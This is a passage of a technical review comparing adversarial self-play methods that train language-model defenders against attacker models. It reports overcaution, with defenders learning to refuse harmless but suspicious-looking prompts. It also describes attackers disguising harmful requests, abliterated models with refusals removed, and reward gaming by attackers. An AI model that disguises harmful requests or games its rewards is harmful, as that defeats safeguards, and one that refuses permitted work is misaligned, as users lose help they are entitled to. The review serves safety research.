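Real defenders can tell many prompts apart, but the same arithmetic applies to any group they can't tell apart. Suppose 100 prompts look the same to the defender and 40 of them are harmful. Refusing them all earns 80 points and complying with them all earns 40, so the defender learns to refuse all 100, including the 60 harmless ones. This may help explain why Self-RedTeam increased refusals of benign prompts that looked harmful, while the four ordinary models refused slightly fewer of XSTest's plain benign prompts.

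### Best replies to every prompt

For AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues build a stronger result on their point that the best answer to a prompt is the same whoever sent it. They treat the defender as a table with a separate entry for every prompt, so its objective splits into a separate problem for each entry. Each problem has exactly one solution, of the same form as in the training of a single model:

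$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\mathrm{def}}(c,s,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Given the defender's best replies, the attacker's problem also has a single solution, so the game has only one Nash equilibrium. The defender would not normally refuse every request at that equilibrium, because AdvGame rewards it for complying with benign ones.

The KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique, but it also prevents the defender from reducing the probability of an unsafe reply to zero. Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe reply 1% of the time, and every safe reply scores one point more than the unsafe one. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues use, the probability of an unsafe reply falls to about one in two million.

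A more serious difficulty is that the table's defender knows $c$ and $s$. The real defender sees only $x$ and has to infer the rest, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge. A question about opening a locked car, for instance, could come from a seed about theft or from one about lost keys. The best reply then depends on the probability that the seed was harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{p\,\rho(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p\,\rho(x\mid\text{harmful})+(1-p)\,\rho(x\mid\text{benign})}$$

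Here $\rho(x\mid\text{harmful})$ is how often the attacker produces prompt $x$ from harmful seeds, and $\rho(x\mid\text{benign})$ is how often it produces $x$ from benign ones. The defender's best reply therefore depends on the attacker. Self-RedTeam avoids this problem because its judge labels the rewritten prompt instead of the seed, although the defender still has to predict the label.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium for MAGIC, called a *subgame perfect Nash equilibrium*. It requires the defender to give a best reply to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends:

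$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big]\quad\text{for every }x$$

where $r_D$ is the defender's reward. The attacker then chooses its best strategy against those replies. Wen and colleagues prove that if every prompt has some fallback reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0, then every reply the defender might give also scores at least 0. If one reply scored below 0, the defender could improve its average by using the fallback in its place.

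This guarantee covers each individual reply, so it rules out the defender in the earlier example that was unsafe half the time. It also rules out constant refusal if any benign prompt has an answer that scores higher than refusing. But the extra safety comes directly from the stricter definition, since the proof needs only a defender that replies optimally to every prompt and does not depend on the attacker's strategy. MAGIC's experiments also depart from the theory, because the refusal reward depends on whether the original seed was harmful, which the defender cannot see.

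### What the attacker is for

Liu and colleagues' argument that fixing either player "nullifies the safety guarantee" is not quite right for an idealised defender with unlimited data. Suppose a fixed attacker sent every possible prompt at least occasionally, the defender could learn a separate reply to each, and the judge's scores depended only on the prompt and the reply. The defender would then eventually learn the best reply to every prompt without the attacker needing to adapt.

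In practice, no training run can cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and Self-RedTeam uses 26,000 seeds. Suppose the defender fails on one prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 26,000 prompts would contain about three failures, while an attacker that succeeded 10% of the time would find about 2,600 with the same number of prompts. An attacker is useful because it concentrates limited training on the defender's mistakes. Because the defender uses the same parameters for every prompt, this training can also change its replies to prompts that the attacker never sends.

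AdvGame's results fit this explanation. When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to produce correctly formatted prompts, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded against the resulting defender 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker also learned to win. However, full training also reduced compliance with WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts, from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama but only from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the weaker Llama attacker produced too narrow a range of difficult benign prompts. They propose adding varied benign examples from other sources but did not test this.

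### Cycling and two kinds of convergence

When two models keep adapting to each other, they may circle around an equilibrium without settling there. The game with indistinguishable prompts already produced such a cycle when each player jumped to its best response, and small steps can produce one too. Let the attacker choose $p$, the share of harmful prompts, and let the defender choose $a$, the share of prompts it answers. The defender's average reward is

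$$V(p,a)=2p+2a-6pa$$

and the equilibrium is again $p=a=1/3$.

Suppose both players adjust their shares at once, each by a small step in the direction that improves its own reward:

$$a\leftarrow a+\eta(2-6p),\qquad p\leftarrow p-\eta(2-6a)$$

With $\eta=1/60$ and a start at $p=1/2$ and $a=1/3$, a full circuit takes about 63 updates. The defender's answer rate falls to about 15% and then rises to about 54%, and the pair ends 37% farther from the equilibrium than it started. Yet the averages of $p$ and $a$ over the circuit are both within 0.01 of one third.

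*Average-policy convergence* means that the average of all strategies so far approaches an equilibrium, even if the current strategies keep changing. *Last-iterate convergence* means that the current strategies approach an equilibrium. Developers usually release one final model, so if only the average converges, that model could come from a point in training where it answers too many harmful prompts or refuses too many benign ones.

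One way to use the average is to keep old models and choose among them at random. In fictitious play, a classical method for solving games, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. In finite zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Ma and colleagues did something similar by keeping populations of old attackers and defenders, but storing and running many large models is expensive.

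A pull towards a fixed reference can make the last strategies converge instead. In the example above, if each update also moved both players slightly more than 0.5% of the way back to their reference values, they would spiral inward instead of outward. They would settle at the original equilibrium if the reference values were also one third, and at a slightly different point otherwise. The KL penalty has a similar stabilising effect.

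AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, borrows from Nash mirror descent, a method for training on preferences in which a model competes against a mixture of its latest version and its reference model. Nash mirror descent has been proven to have last-iterate convergence for policies stored as tables. The proof does not apply to AdvGame, which approximates the mixture with a moving average of the network's parameters.

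The moving average still had a large effect in practice. AdvGame uses it both to generate training text and as the final model. Without it, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. But in the version that uses GRPO, generating text from the moving average raised the rate from 22.3% to 55.6%. A slower-moving opponent does not help every learning algorithm, and GRPO relies more heavily on text from the current model.

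Wen and colleagues looked for signs of convergence by matching attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 HarmBench prompts. A late defender that lost to early attackers would suggest cycling. The attacker improved early on, the defender then adapted, and the game stabilised, so they conclude that it reached an equilibrium. Stability against MAGIC's own attackers does not establish this, because a Nash equilibrium also requires that no other attack strategy would do better against the defender. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack from outside the game, still succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench prompts against the trained 7B Qwen defender.

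## Should attacker and defender be separate models?

Self-RedTeam uses the same parameters to attack and to defend. Other methods separate the roles, using either two complete models or two small sets of extra parameters on one frozen model. Most of them beat Self-RedTeam in their developers' own tests. But they usually also change the rewards, the judge or the learning algorithm, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the roles.

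### Two roles in one set of parameters

A shared model saves memory because the training system stores and updates one network instead of two. Liu and colleagues therefore offer Self-RedTeam as a drop-in replacement for standard safety training. La Malfa and colleagues, who argue against full sharing, accept that it makes training more stable. Sharing might also help the defender, since a model that has learned to disguise harmful requests may be better at recognising them.

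One drawback of using the same model for both roles is that a well-aligned model tends to refuse to write attacks. Wen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests, and training the same parameters to defend may make such refusals more common. Paulus and colleagues worry instead that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is "necessarily" unsafe as a defender. That claim is too strong, because disguising a request is different from carrying it out. Still, a developer who trains a separate attacker can keep it private and release only the defender.

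The two roles' updates may also interfere with each other. Let $V(\theta_A,\theta_D)$ be the defender's average score when the attacker has parameters $\theta_A$ and the defender has $\theta_D$. The defender's update follows the gradient $g_D=\partial V/\partial\theta_D$, the direction that raises its score fastest. The attacker's update follows $g_A=-\partial V/\partial\theta_A$. In a shared model, both updates change the same parameters. After a small step of size $\eta$, the improvement of each role against the other role's old version is approximately

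$$\text{defender: }\;\eta\big(\|g_D\|^2+g_A\cdot g_D\big),\qquad \text{attacker: }\;\eta\big(\|g_A\|^2+g_A\cdot g_D\big)$$

With separate models, the term $g_A\cdot g_D$ disappears. This term is negative when the two roles pull the parameters in opposing directions. In a shared model, if both gradients have length 1, each role makes 40% of the progress it would make alone when the product is −0.6, and 160% when it is +0.6. This difference would not show up in the game score, because the term affects both sides equally and cancels out.

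La Malfa and colleagues base their objection on the same product. They argue that a shared model drifts towards *self-consistency*, in which its attacks and defences suit each other and the attacks put little pressure on the defender. For example, when the defender resists an attack, the shared update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. But training a separate attacker would also make a failed attack less likely. Only the product term is specific to sharing a model, and La Malfa and colleagues do not show that it is usually negative.

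### AdvGame's two models

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues train a Qwen2.5 7B defender against a second copy of the same model. When the defender is Llama 3.1 8B, they use an abliterated version as the attacker because the ordinary one refuses to write attacks.

1. The attacker receives a harmful or benign seed prompt and writes two new versions of it.
2. A language-model judge checks whether each version keeps the seed's meaning.
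3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful version. It sees neither the seed nor the seed's class.
4. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, which gives the defender its training comparisons.
5. The judge compares the two winning replies to decide which version was the better attack.
6. Both models update on their own winners and losers.

A faithful version automatically beats an unfaithful one. If neither is faithful, the step skips that seed. Step 5 uses the winning replies so that the attacker practises against a slightly better defender than the current one.

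The judge's criterion depends on the seed and on which model it is judging:

| Seed | Defender should produce | Attacker should draw out |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | The better deflection | The more compliant reply |
| **Benign** | The more compliant reply | The better deflection |

A deflection gives the user safe information related to the request, so AdvGame's ideal reply to a harmful prompt is more helpful than the flat refusal that Self-RedTeam's scoring favours. Swapping the preferences instead of negating them also avoids the gibberish problem described in the first section. If one version of a harmful seed draws gibberish and the other draws a polite deflection, negating the preferences would make the gibberish win as the worse deflection. Swapping them prevents this because the judge compares the replies only on compliance.

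The defender learns with the DPO loss from the first section. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\phi(x_w)-h_\phi(x_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_w$ is the winning prompt, $x_l$ is the losing one, and $\phi$ denotes the attacker's parameters. As before, $h_\phi$ is a log-ratio, now of a prompt's probability under the attacker to its probability under the attacker's reference model. This loss only approximates the theory, because Paulus and colleagues' derivation averages the log-odds of winning over the many replies a prompt can draw, while training on sampled comparisons fits the average probability. If one prompt beats another 98% of the time on half of the reply pairs and 50% of the time on the rest, its average probability of winning is 74%, but averaging the log-odds gives a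 probability of about 88%. Training still teaches the attacker which prompt is better, but less strongly than the theory prescribes.

Each model's training text comes from the moving average of its parameters that the previous section introduced. After every step, the average becomes

$$\pi^{\gamma}_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\pi^{\gamma}_{t}+\gamma\,\pi_\theta$$

Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma=0.95$ and call it the decay rate. A decay rate of 0.95 normally means the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, but their printed formula gives 95% of the weight to the new parameters.

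### Where AdvGame does better and worse

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. GPT-4o judged whether replies were harmful. All scores in the table are percentages. Among the four utility tests, IFBench measures instruction following, and ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user questions. DAN is a collection of attack prompts that people shared online.

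| Test | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility (higher is better)** | | | | | | |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| ArenaHard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| **Attack success (lower is better)** | | | | | | |
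| HarmBench, adversarial | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| **Benign compliance (higher is better)** | | | | | | |
| WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

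Attacks succeeded less often against AdvGame than against Self-RedTeam in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception is DAN on Llama, where attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. The AdvGame version of Llama also refused about 30% of WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts, slightly more than Self-RedTeam did. On Qwen, AdvGame complied slightly less often than Self-RedTeam on both benign tests.

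The Llama comparison needs some caution because Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy of the model with the public code, whereas for Qwen they used the models that Liu and colleagues had released. Their Llama copy refused 27.2% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, compared with the 6.4% that Liu and colleagues reported. Its AlpacaEval 2 score also fell by more than half, compared with a fall of 13.5% in the original work. The two groups used different judges and settings, but this seems unlikely to account for such large gaps. One possible explanation is that Paulus and colleagues trained without the supervised examples that protect answer quality, which Liu and colleagues treat as optional.

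AdvGame also had far more computing power. Each run could use 16 H200 processors for up to 48 hours, or 768 processor-hours, while Self-RedTeam's runs took roughly 8 to 16 processor-hours. Part of the difference comes from AdvGame's judges, which have 32 or 70 billion parameters.

To get closer to Self-RedTeam's design, Paulus and colleagues also trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO and individual scores. On Qwen, this version's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for standard AdvGame. On Llama, it cut the attack success rate to 1.5% on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN, but it complied with only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts.

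LifelongSA had a more extreme version of this problem. Like AdvGame, it trains a separate attacker and defender, but it freezes one while fine-tuning the other on selected outputs. Paulus and colleagues tested LifelongSA's released Llama 3 8B defender and found attack success rates below 1% on both WildJailbreak and DAN. But the defender complied with only 11.2% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts and scored 4.4% on ArenaHard. Using separate models evidently doesn't prevent a defender from learning to refuse too much.

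### Teaching the attacker first

In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues address the attacker's reluctance with supervised training before the game begins. They start from SorryBench, which contains 440 plain harmful prompts and 8,800 rewrites that use 20 strategies, such as role-playing and persuasion. SorryBench doesn't explain how to get from each plain prompt to its rewrite, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate that reasoning. They used another model to rewrite 20,000 benign prompts from WildJailbreak. The attacker learns to imitate all these examples, which gives it a repertoire to build on.

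Training then alternates between the two models, using 15,000 harmful and 15,000 benign seeds. While the attacker is frozen, it writes one prompt per seed and the defender produces a group of replies, which GRPO compares. While the defender is frozen, the attacker writes a group of prompts per seed and the defender answers each one.

MAGIC's rewards resemble Self-RedTeam's, but without a faithfulness reward, the attacker can gain by turning a harmful seed into an innocent question. Suppose the harm and refusal rewards are both set to 1. A defender that answers the innocent question helpfully earns 1 for a harmless response but loses 1 for not refusing, because the refusal reward still treats the seed as harmful. The attacker has cut the defender's score from 2 to 0 without eliciting a harmful response. The KL penalty and the supervised start discourage this behaviour but don't remove the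 incentive.

The next table gives three percentages in each cell: the original model, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC.

| Model | Attack success, WildGuardTest (adversarial) | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Compliance, WildJailbreak (benign) | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 / 25.5 / 2.3 | 70.1 / 44.2 / 19.8 | 32.7 / 32.3 / 4.3 | 99.2 / 98.0 / 96.8 | 94.0 / 90.4 / 94.5 |
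| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.8 / 6.5 / 0.9 | 58.3 / 40.2 / 7.6 | 17.3 / 13.6 / 0.3 | 100.0 / 99.2 / 94.4 | 93.6 / 92.4 / 88.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 / 9.4 / 1.2 | 65.9 / 21.4 / 14.7 | 51.7 / 23.9 / 5.0 | 99.2 / 93.6 / 96.8 | 90.8 / 94.9 / 93.2 |

MAGIC was safer than Self-RedTeam on every attack test in the table, and its 7B Qwen and Llama defenders kept most of their helpfulness. The 14B model lost more. Its compliance fell by about five points on both benign tests, and its AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 38.1% to 31.0%, while Self-RedTeam's rose to 42.5%.

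Wen and colleagues tested the released Self-RedTeam models for Qwen but copied the Llama figures from Liu and colleagues' paper, which used a different classifier for grading. MAGIC may also have an advantage because Qwen3Guard, the classifier that graded these tests, also supplied MAGIC's training rewards.

### Two adapters on one frozen model

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), by La Malfa and colleagues, separates the roles without a second full model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction:

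$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ controls how many parameters the correction has, and $\alpha$ controls its strength. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but a rank-16 correction to it needs 128,000 parameters. The attacker and defender each have their own corrections, called *adapters*, so an update to one cannot change the other's parameters. The largest adapter that La Malfa and colleagues trained added about 2% to the 14B model's parameters, and a full run took five hours on three H200 processors.

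ABS uses the same rewards, learning algorithm, judge and source of seeds as Self-RedTeam, so it is the closest available test of separating the attacker from the defender. Each cell again lists results for the original model, Self-RedTeam and ABS, in that order. The last column is average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests.

| Qwen2.5 model | Attack success, WildGuardTest (adversarial) | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Reasoning and mathematics |
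|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 28.2 / 23.4 / 12.2 | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1 | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0 | 74.5 / 67.1 / 73.8 |
| 7B | 27.9 / 17.8 / 16.9 | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6 | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3 | 85.0 / 81.8 / 84.7 |
| 14B | 14.6 / 11.6 / 13.1 | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6 | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6 | 87.4 / 87.8 / 87.4 |

ABS is clearly better than Self-RedTeam at 3B. At 7B the results are mixed, and at 14B Self-RedTeam does better on five of the seven scores for harmful prompts. If shared parameters always made the game collapse into self-consistency, separation should have helped at every size. A larger network may have more capacity for both roles.

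The attackers' success rates are better evidence for La Malfa and colleagues' view. On 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, ABS's 3B and 7B attackers succeeded against the original Qwen models 35% and 24% of the time, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's. When each method's attackers faced the other's defenders, ABS attackers succeeded in 17% (3B) and 18% (7B) of attempts, and Self-RedTeam's in 6% at both sizes. Both the attacker and the defender differ between these pairings, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

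Even here, the methods differ in more than separation, since Self-RedTeam updates every parameter and ABS updates at most a few percent. That could explain why ABS kept the 3B model's reasoning scores intact. Some ABS runs also collapsed and produced strings of exclamation marks. The claim that ABS makes the 7B model more willing to answer benign prompts is uncertain. The original model's XSTest compliance was 91.2%, and La Malfa and colleagues report 88.4% after ABS in one table and 91.5% in another.

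### More feedback for the attacker

As the first section noted, an attacker trained with GRPO learns nothing when all its attempts fail equally. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker alone before the defender starts to learn and rewards the attacker for more than success.

The attacker first trains against a fixed GPT-4.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that without this stage the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a strong attacker. An abliterated Llama model, whose refusals had been removed but which had not trained as an attacker, succeeded against GPT-4.1 about 14% of the time, compared with about 70% for a trained Qwen2.5 7B attacker.

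GPT-4.1 is also the judge and gives scores between 0 and 1. One score measures how far the defender's reply fulfils the harmful request. Another rates the attacker's prompt for coherence, faithfulness to the request and use of the assigned strategy, so a failed attack can still provide useful feedback. For attackers that reason before writing, a third score penalises reasoning that is unfocused or abandons the task.

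If the algorithm simply added these scores, the one with the widest spread would dominate. AdvGRPO therefore normalises each score within its group before combining them:

$$\hat A_i=\mathrm{normalise}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\frac{r_{c,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_c)}{\mathrm{std}(r_c)}\Big)$$

Here $c$ labels the type of score and $w_c$ is its weight. Suppose four attacks score 1, 1, 0 and 0 for success and 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 for prompt quality. Adding the raw scores gives advantages of about +0.78, +1.18, −1.18 and −0.78, so success mostly determines them. Normalising each type first, with equal weights, gives 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, so prompt quality counts as much as success.

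The attacker and defender then take turns learning, with ten updates each. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's success score. Benign requests go straight to the defender, which is rewarded for helpful answers, so unlike in the other four games, the attacker is never trained to make harmless requests look dangerous.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 7B defender against either a 7B or a 14B attacker. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 85.9% to 31.7% with the 7B attacker and to 21.2% with the 14B attacker. On DAN, it fell from 39.3% to 25.7% and 24.0%, respectively. The 14B attacker also made the defender more cautious. Compliance with WildJailbreak's benign prompts fell from 99.2% to 88.8%, compared with 95.6% for the 7B attacker. MMLU scores barely changed. During training, the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings, which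 Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest may explain the weaker results on DAN.

The figures for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam come from Paulus and colleagues' paper. Neither AdvGRPO nor AdvGame changed compliance with XSTest's benign prompts much. AdvGRPO scored 95.6%, the same as the original Qwen model in that set of tests, while AdvGame scored 81.2%, compared with 82.4% for the original model in its tests. On WildJailbreak attacks, where lower is better, AdvGame scored 8.5% and AdvGRPO 21.2%. That gap is larger than the difference between the original model's scores in the two sets of tests would suggest, but the results still aren't directly comparable.

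### Adding a third role

All these methods use a fixed judge. TriPlay-RL, a 2026 method by Tan and colleagues, adds an evaluator as a third role beside the attacker and defender. La Malfa and colleagues say its purpose is to stabilise the training of the other two. An evaluator that learns during the game could adapt to new attacks, which a fixed judge can't do. But the reward would then change during training too. If the evaluator learned to rate certain harmful replies as safe and the defender learned to produce them, the game scores would still look excellent. Such an evaluator would therefore need verdicts from outside the game to keep it accurate.

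### Design choices and fair comparisons

| Method | Parameters | Reward structure | Judge | Order of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One fully shared model | Zero-sum core, plus format and faithfulness rewards | Classifier labels | Both roles in one update |
| AdvGame | Two models | General-sum, with swapped preferences | Language model compares pairs | Both models at every step |
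| MAGIC | Two models | Zero-sum core, plus a format reward for the attacker | Classifier labels | Alternating phases |
| ABS | Two adapters on a frozen shared model | Same as Self-RedTeam | Classifier labels | A separate update for each adapter |
| AdvGRPO | Two models, each with adapters | Opposed on harmful requests, plus separate rewards for prompt quality and helpfulness | Language model scores each output | Alternating, ten updates each |

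Scores from different papers don't reliably show which row is best. Paulus and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 69.6% on WildJailbreak for the original Qwen2.5 7B model, while Wen and colleagues measured 70.1%, Bullwinkel and colleagues 85.9%, Liu and colleagues 86.4% and La Malfa and colleagues 89.7%. For the Self-RedTeam version, reported rates range from 41.1% to 72.6%. Differences in judges and test settings can therefore affect scores as much as differences between training methods.

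Comparisons within a single project are more reliable. Paulus and colleagues changed only the type of judge in AdvGame. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when the judge compared pairs of replies and 30.8% when it scored each reply alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often the models should take turns updating, with three runs of each version. Attack success averaged 21.8% when the models switched every ten updates and 22.9% when they switched after every one, a difference well within the variation between runs. Combining AdvGRPO's scores before normalising them raised the average to 30.4%, but those runs varied so much that the effect is uncertain.

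The case for swapped preferences rests on the argument about gibberish, since none of the ablations that Paulus and colleagues describe compares them with negated preferences. The effect of sharing one model between the roles hasn't been isolated either, because ABS changes the number of trainable parameters as well as separating the roles. Training one adapter to play both roles, with everything else as in ABS, would isolate it.

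## How much does an adapting attacker add?

The simplest way to measure what an attacker adds is to train a defender without one, as Liu and colleagues did for all five of their Self-RedTeam models. The *defender-only* version still trains with reinforcement learning, but on a fixed list of prompts. They trained both this version and the self-play version with and without the supervised examples that protect answer quality. Each cell in the table gives the defender-only percentage, then the self-play percentage.

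| Model | WildJailbreak attacks, no examples | WildJailbreak attacks, with examples | DAN attacks, no examples | DAN attacks, with examples | Benign compliance, no examples | Benign compliance, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.1 → 51.0 | 65.5 → 53.9 | 18.6 → 12.7 | 32.8 → 33.0 | 96.5 → 94.8 | 98.5 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4 → 31.8 | 56.6 → 48.9 | 12.4 → 5.8 | 21.4 → 22.2 | 98.5 → 94.0 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
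| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.4 → 27.2 | 50.5 → 37.2 | 12.2 → 4.0 | 10.4 → 10.6 | 98.3 → 95.5 | 98.8 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 → 14.0 | 25.9 → 21.4 | 19.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.9 | 95.2 → 85.2 | 94.1 → 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 69.5 → 53.6 | 43.2 → 24.0 | 54.2 → 53.7 | 45.2 → 39.6 | 94.4 → 91.8 | 89.4 → 80.6 |

On WildJailbreak, self-play helped most when neither version used the supervised examples. Attacks then succeeded 16 to 28 percentage points less often after self-play than after defender-only training. When both versions used the examples, the gap was only 4.5 to 13.3 points for the four ordinary models. For the 7B Qwen model, adding the examples hardly changed the attack success rate after defender-only training, but it removed much of self-play's advantage by raising the rate after self-play from 31.8% to 48.9%.

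On DAN, self-play with the examples gave the four ordinary models no advantage. Their results on HarmBench's adversarial prompts differed by two points or less, in both directions. Gaps this small may be noise, since Liu and colleagues' two sets of results for Self-RedTeam on Llama differ by more than two points on both WildJailbreak and DAN.

Self-play also made every model refuse more of WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts, with or without the examples. Some of its added safety may therefore come from greater caution.

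For the 14B Qwen model with the examples, Liu and colleagues report a further 17.33% improvement in safety over defender-only training. This appears to be the average relative change over 11 measures, since calculating that average from the published rates gives almost the same figure. More than half of the improvement comes from WildGuardTest's plain harmful prompts, where the attack success rate fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. The average over the other ten measures is about 9%.

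### Disguised prompts or a moving opponent?

Even the large gaps don't show that adaptation caused them. The defender-only models seem to have practised only on plain prompts, whereas the attacker rewrote half of the prompts in self-play. WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts are disguised requests, so any practice with disguised requests might help, whether or not the attacker adapts.

Self-play also trains on 50% more samples. The extra samples are probably the attacker's outputs, because the attacker writes one text for each of half the prompts, while the defender still answers every prompt once. The defender therefore gets no additional answers to train on, but training on the attacker's outputs updates the parameters the two share.

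A better control would keep the rewriting but stop the attacker from improving. Paulus and colleagues come close to this with a version of AdvGame in which the attacker learns to produce correctly formatted prompts but gets no reward for beating the defender. The table compares this version with two others, each changing a different part of the method. All figures are attack success rates (%) on Qwen2.5 7B.

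| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench, adversarial | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The attacker that never learned to win still produced most of the full method's reduction: 99% on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. If the same holds for Self-RedTeam, much of its advantage over defender-only training comes from the disguised prompts themselves.

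Adapting the attacker did reduce the success rate of the remaining attacks, by half on WildJailbreak and by almost a third on DAN. Paulus and colleagues report that it had little effect on usefulness. Halving the remaining failures matters a good deal to a developer whose model receives millions of prompts.

### Choices that matter more than the attacker

In AdvGame, the judge and the moving average each had a larger effect than training the attacker to win. On WildJailbreak, removing the attacker's reward for winning raised the attack success rate by 8 points. Having the judge score replies separately raised it by 22 points, and removing the moving average raised it by 41. Training against a fixed attacker with the original judge and the moving average therefore led to a lower attack success rate than training against an adapting attacker without one of them.

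These effects depend on the rest of the method. The moving average helped AdvGame's DPO version but harmed the GRPO version. Comparing replies in pairs made the GRPO version safer but noticeably less useful, so Paulus and colleagues scored each reply separately for that version's main results.

Private reasoning also has a large effect on answer quality. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Self-RedTeam in which neither role reasons before writing. Without the supervised examples, the 14B Qwen model scored 37.7% on AlpacaEval 2 in this version, compared with 21.0% when it reasoned privately. Defender-only training with private reasoning gave a similarly low score of 22.5%, so most of the loss in answer quality seems to come from the reasoning format and not from the game. Wen and colleagues also found that the format reduced the defender's general ability, so in MAGIC they require it only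 of the attacker.

For the Qwen models, this simpler version was also safer than the full method with reasoning and supervised examples. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time instead of 53.9% at 3B, 37.3% instead of 48.9% at 7B, and 30.8% instead of 37.2% at 14B. But the models refused disguised benign prompts somewhat more often.

On Llama, the trade-off was much worse. Without private reasoning, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but the model refused 47% of the disguised benign prompts. With reasoning, but still without the supervised examples, it refused 15% of them. Reasoning may help Llama recognise that a suspicious-looking request is harmless.

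### Attacks from outside the game

A fixed list of prompts cannot adapt to a defence, so both groups also tested the finished defender with attack programs that can. Liu and colleagues used PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves a population of readable prompts) and X-Teaming (which plans an attack over several turns of conversation).

PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51% in relative terms across the three Qwen models. AutoDAN's fell from 55.5% to 33.6% on the 7B model but only from 51.8% to 45.2% on the 3B model. X-Teaming remained the most successful attack, with rates of 62%, 80% and 66% against the trained 3B, 7B and 14B models. Training reduced its success rate on the 7B model by only eight points, or four of the 50 harmful requests in the test. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why it offers less protection against attacks spread over a conversation.

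Paulus and colleagues tested PAIR, GCG and TAP, a method related to PAIR that explores several lines of attack at once. They also used AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten tries at each request. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests, in percent.

| Model | Defence | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
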